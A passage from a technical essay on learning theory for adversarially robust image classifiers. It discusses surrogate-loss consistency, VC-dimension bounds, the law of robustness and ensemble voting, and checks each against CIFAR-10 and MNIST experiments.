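The bagging theorems assume that RERM finds the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors. Bartoldson and colleagues instead followed a common recipe, altering each training image with a ten-step PGD attack and then training the network to minimise the TRADES loss. On test images, even 40-step PGD misses some successful perturbations, so accuracy measured with it is about one point higher than with AutoAttack. AutoAttack can miss perturbations too, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than those in the table. Training against a weak attack can fail altogether. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* trained models against an attack based on random tokens, and none of any size met the 10% target against the stronger attack.

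The surrogate loss used in training is a second approximation. A surrogate loss is consistent if any sequence of classifiers that minimizes its expected value in the limit also minimizes the risk in the limit. Hinge loss and cross-entropy are consistent in ordinary binary classification, but under attack no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. Suppose all the data are at x = 0, each label has probability 1/2, and the adversary can move x by up to r. A predictor that outputs 0.01 at zero and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can always reach an output with the wrong sign. Its expected hinge loss under attack is 1.01. A predictor that outputs 0.01 everywhere has an expected hinge loss of 1, the lowest possible, and a robust risk of 1/2. Shrinking 0.01 toward zero brings the first predictor's loss toward the minimum, but its robust risk stays at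 1.

Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed characterised the losses that are consistent for every distribution. These losses include the ramp loss used in Rademacher bounds, which isn't convex and is harder to minimise. Frank later proved that, under some conditions on the distribution, convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It isn't unique in the example, because "always +1" and "always −1" are equally good. These results concern the best predictor of any kind, so they don't guarantee that a network of fixed size will minimise robust risk.

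Robust training also seems to depend much more on some examples than on others. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that it labelled correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely changed the final robustness. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced it. In the theory, every training example imposes the same requirement, that the classifier be right on all of U(x). Imposing that requirement on images near the boundary apparently did little to improve robustness on test images.

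The assumption of independent examples often fails too. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with the Gaussian model, in which on the order of √p unlabelled inputs can make up for a shortage of labels. But because comparisons of training methods usually exclude extra data, their method uses altered copies of the labelled images instead of new ones. These copies aren't independent draws, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Synthetic images also weaken the guarantee, which then applies to the generative model's distribution and may not hold for real photographs if their distribution differs.

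### What the d/ε rate promises a real network

The VC dimension d of a ReLU network is at least of order N and also grows with depth, so d = N is a low estimate. In the realizable setting, the optimal bound on robust risk is a constant times d/n, and the constant is 60 in Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound on expected risk. The table applies this to three of the network sizes in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

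| Parameters | Training images | d/n | 60d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 50,000 | 5,340 | 320,400 |
| 316 million | 100 million | 3.2 | 190 |
| 6 million | 100 million | 0.06 | 3.6 |

A risk can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. In the first row, guaranteeing a robust risk of at most 10% would take 2.67 billion images with a constant of 1, and 160 billion with a constant of 60. Only the entry of 0.06 looks informative, and it depends on both generous assumptions. Multiplying d by 28, the number of layers in the smallest network, would raise that entry to 1.7. With 50,000 images and the proved constant, the bound guarantees a robust risk of at most 25% only if d is at most 208.

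These calculations also assume that there are two classes and that some network has zero robust risk. If the lowest robust risk is positive, the agnostic bound is larger still. The guarantee applies to a vote of RERM hypotheses. For a single network trained by RERM, the relevant dimension is v, which can be smaller or larger than d and may be infinite.

Ordinary PAC theory is no more informative about practical networks. After ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10 correctly labels 96% of CIFAR-10's unaltered test images, although the d/ε rate gives no guarantee for this case either. Both this rate and the one for robust learning must hold for the worst distribution, and photographs are evidently much easier to learn.

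At a fixed n, the ratio d/n in the bound also rises with network size N, whereas the fitted loss falls. This mismatch doesn't make the upper bound wrong, but the bound doesn't explain why larger networks are more robust.

### Can a network be too small to be robust?

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Binghui Li and colleagues offered an explanation that does favour large networks. They proved that on well-separated data, a moderately sized network can have zero robust training error, while low robust risk can require a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension. This is true even when a halfspace classifies the unaltered data perfectly.

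Some data that a halfspace classifies without ordinary errors can be classified robustly only by an exponentially large network. The construction starts with points whose last input coordinate is 1/2 and whose other p − 1 coordinates form a grid with spacing greater than 2r. Each point gets an arbitrary label, then the positive points move up by r/2 in the last coordinate and the negative points move down by r/2. The last coordinate now determines every label, so a halfspace makes no ordinary errors. But the adversary can undo the shift, so a robust classifier must give the original grid points their assigned labels. A class of VC dimension d can't do this for every assignment once the grid has more than d points. If the grid is many times larger than d, some assignment forces every hypothesis in the class to make robust errors on a constant share of the points. At r = 8/255 and p = 3,072,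 the grid can have about 10^3,698 points. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so for some assignments a robust network needs a number of parameters exponential in p.

This theorem concerns L, the lowest robust risk in H, which more data can't reduce. The sample-size theorems bound only how far the learned classifier's robust risk exceeds L. L can be large even when the training error is low. In the grid example, a network can fit the few training examples even though no network of its size is robust on the whole distribution.

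Natural images probably don't resemble such a grid. Neighbouring points on the grid have unrelated labels, whereas a slightly changed photograph of a horse is usually still a photograph of a horse. Li and colleagues also proved that if the data lie on a surface of dimension k, a network size exponential in k is enough, and can be necessary. The fitted scaling formula agrees with the theorem that larger networks should be more robust. In the formula, most of the error that would remain with unlimited scale comes from a floor that no network size removes. People also struggle with the same images, which suggests that expressive power isn't the main cause of that floor.

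### The law of robustness

Another argument for large networks comes from the law of robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021. For suitable distributions with noisy labels, any function from a smoothly parameterised class that fits n examples more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

√(np/N).

A network's Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of its output between any two inputs. Keeping it constant requires on the order of np parameters, where n is the number of training examples and p is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million, ignoring constant factors and using the full input dimension. In 2023 Wu, Huang and Zhang proved that the Lipschitz constant has a lower bound of order n^(1/p) for any distribution with bounded support, regardless of the number of parameters.

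Bubeck and Sellke left open how this law relates to the gap between robust training and test error. In 2026, More and colleagues connected the two for squared loss. Besides the lower bound on the gap described in the last section, they proved that for the very large class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most M, the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss is at most twice that of the ordinary loss. This is because the worst loss at x occurs where the function is highest or lowest within the ball around x. As functions of x, these highest and lowest values also have Lipschitz constant at most M, so the robust loss is the larger of two ordinary losses from the same class.

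They then measured slopes on MNIST. They trained 100 convolutional networks, one for each combination of ten training-set sizes and ten widths, until test loss had failed to improve for ten epochs. After passing the outputs through a function that limits them to between −1 and 1, they computed the steepest slope between any two training images. They excluded five small networks whose slope came out as zero. Taking the effective dimension of MNIST to be 10, they compared the results with the two laws:

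| | Exponent of n | Exponent of N | Slope from 1,000 to 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | 0.5 | −0.5 | × 3.16 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | × 1.26 |
| Measured | 0.16 | 0.03 | × 1.45 |

More and colleagues conclude that the data are closer to the second law, but their experiment can't reliably distinguish the two laws. Both laws set a minimum for the steepest slope anywhere, while the measured slope covers only pairs of training images and may be much smaller. The fit explains just 31% of the variation. Training stopped when test loss worsened, which doesn't ensure that a network has fitted its labels below the noise level. The networks were also trained in the ordinary way and weren't attacked, so the study doesn't test the link to robust generalisation, which is the focus of its theory.

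Chu tested a different theoretical claim on real data and found that the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity didn't grow sharply with depth, width or input dimension. This result supports the view that earlier bounds exaggerated the effect of network size, but it doesn't predict a particular network's robust error.

### Voting over robust networks

One experiment suggested by the bagging proofs is to train several networks adversarially on random parts of the training set and combine their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe using their results to develop better forms of adversarial training as "a particularly compelling direction for future work".

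For large networks, however, the theorem doesn't imply that the vote will do well. Its proof limits the number of left-out errors to 60d, which with 50,000 images is informative only if d is below about 833. When d exceeds the number of images, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows every pattern of mistakes on them, including the one in which all the networks fail together, so poor experimental results wouldn't contradict the theorem. The number of voters is also a problem, because the theorem requires on the order of d\*. Since d is less than 2^(d\*+1), a network with d = 267 million has d\* of at least 27, and the true value may be far larger.

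In practice, the robustness of a majority vote depends on how often the same altered image fools most of the networks. Suppose three networks each have a robust error of 40%. If no altered image fools two of them, their majority vote has no robust errors. If the same alterations fool all three, the vote's error is also 40%. The vote's error can even reach 60%, if on 60% of test images some alteration fools exactly two networks. Each network is also trained on only part of the data, which may reduce robustness by more than the vote restores.

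Existing ensembles were mostly built for other purposes. MixedNUTS, one of the models in Bunzel's comparison, combines a robust network with an ordinary one to improve accuracy on unaltered images, reaching about 95.2% on CIFAR-10. DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and colleagues published in 2020, trains its networks together so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the others. Neither takes a majority vote over networks trained separately on random subsamples. Weight averaging, part of Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe, combines successive versions of a single network from one training run.

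A direct test would attack the ensemble's majority vote, since an attack on one member can miss the images that fool a majority. It would also need an ensemble trained on the full dataset with different random starting weights, to show whether subsampling matters, and a single network with as many parameters as the whole ensemble, to show whether voting helps beyond adding capacity. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that, for some simple models with random features, an ensemble is equivalent to one wider model. If deep networks behave similarly, scaling up a network may already provide part of the benefit of bagging.

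### Does the theory explain the gap?

The case for applying the theory to practical deep networks rests on how closely its examples resemble real training runs. In the class with private points, RERM fits the attacked training set perfectly but fails on attacked test inputs, and adversarially trained networks show a milder version of the same pattern. The Gaussian model predicts that additional inputs help even without reliable labels, and they do in practice. Li and colleagues prove that a network can be large enough to fit attacked training images but still far too small to be robust on other images, which is consistent with the benefit of larger networks.

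On a more cautious reading, the theory only rules out some explanations. The 2026 theorems show that requiring robustness doesn't increase sample complexity in the worst case over distributions, so the gap can't come from a limit that applies to every learner whenever the VC dimension is finite. The private points show that a low robust training error and a finite d don't together guarantee a low robust risk, so neither can account for good performance when it occurs. Neither result identifies what happens in a particular network. More data and larger networks would also help if the cause were noisy labels, unstable training or a lack of useful features.

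The evidence suggests that the theory applies only to a limited extent to practical deep networks. None of the bounds here is numerically useful for models as large as the leading ones, and the bound with the optimal rate gets worse as networks grow, even though their measured robustness improves. The best CIFAR-10 networks now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images. Overfitting to a small training set can't explain most of that error, and part of it comes from attacked images that people can't label correctly either.
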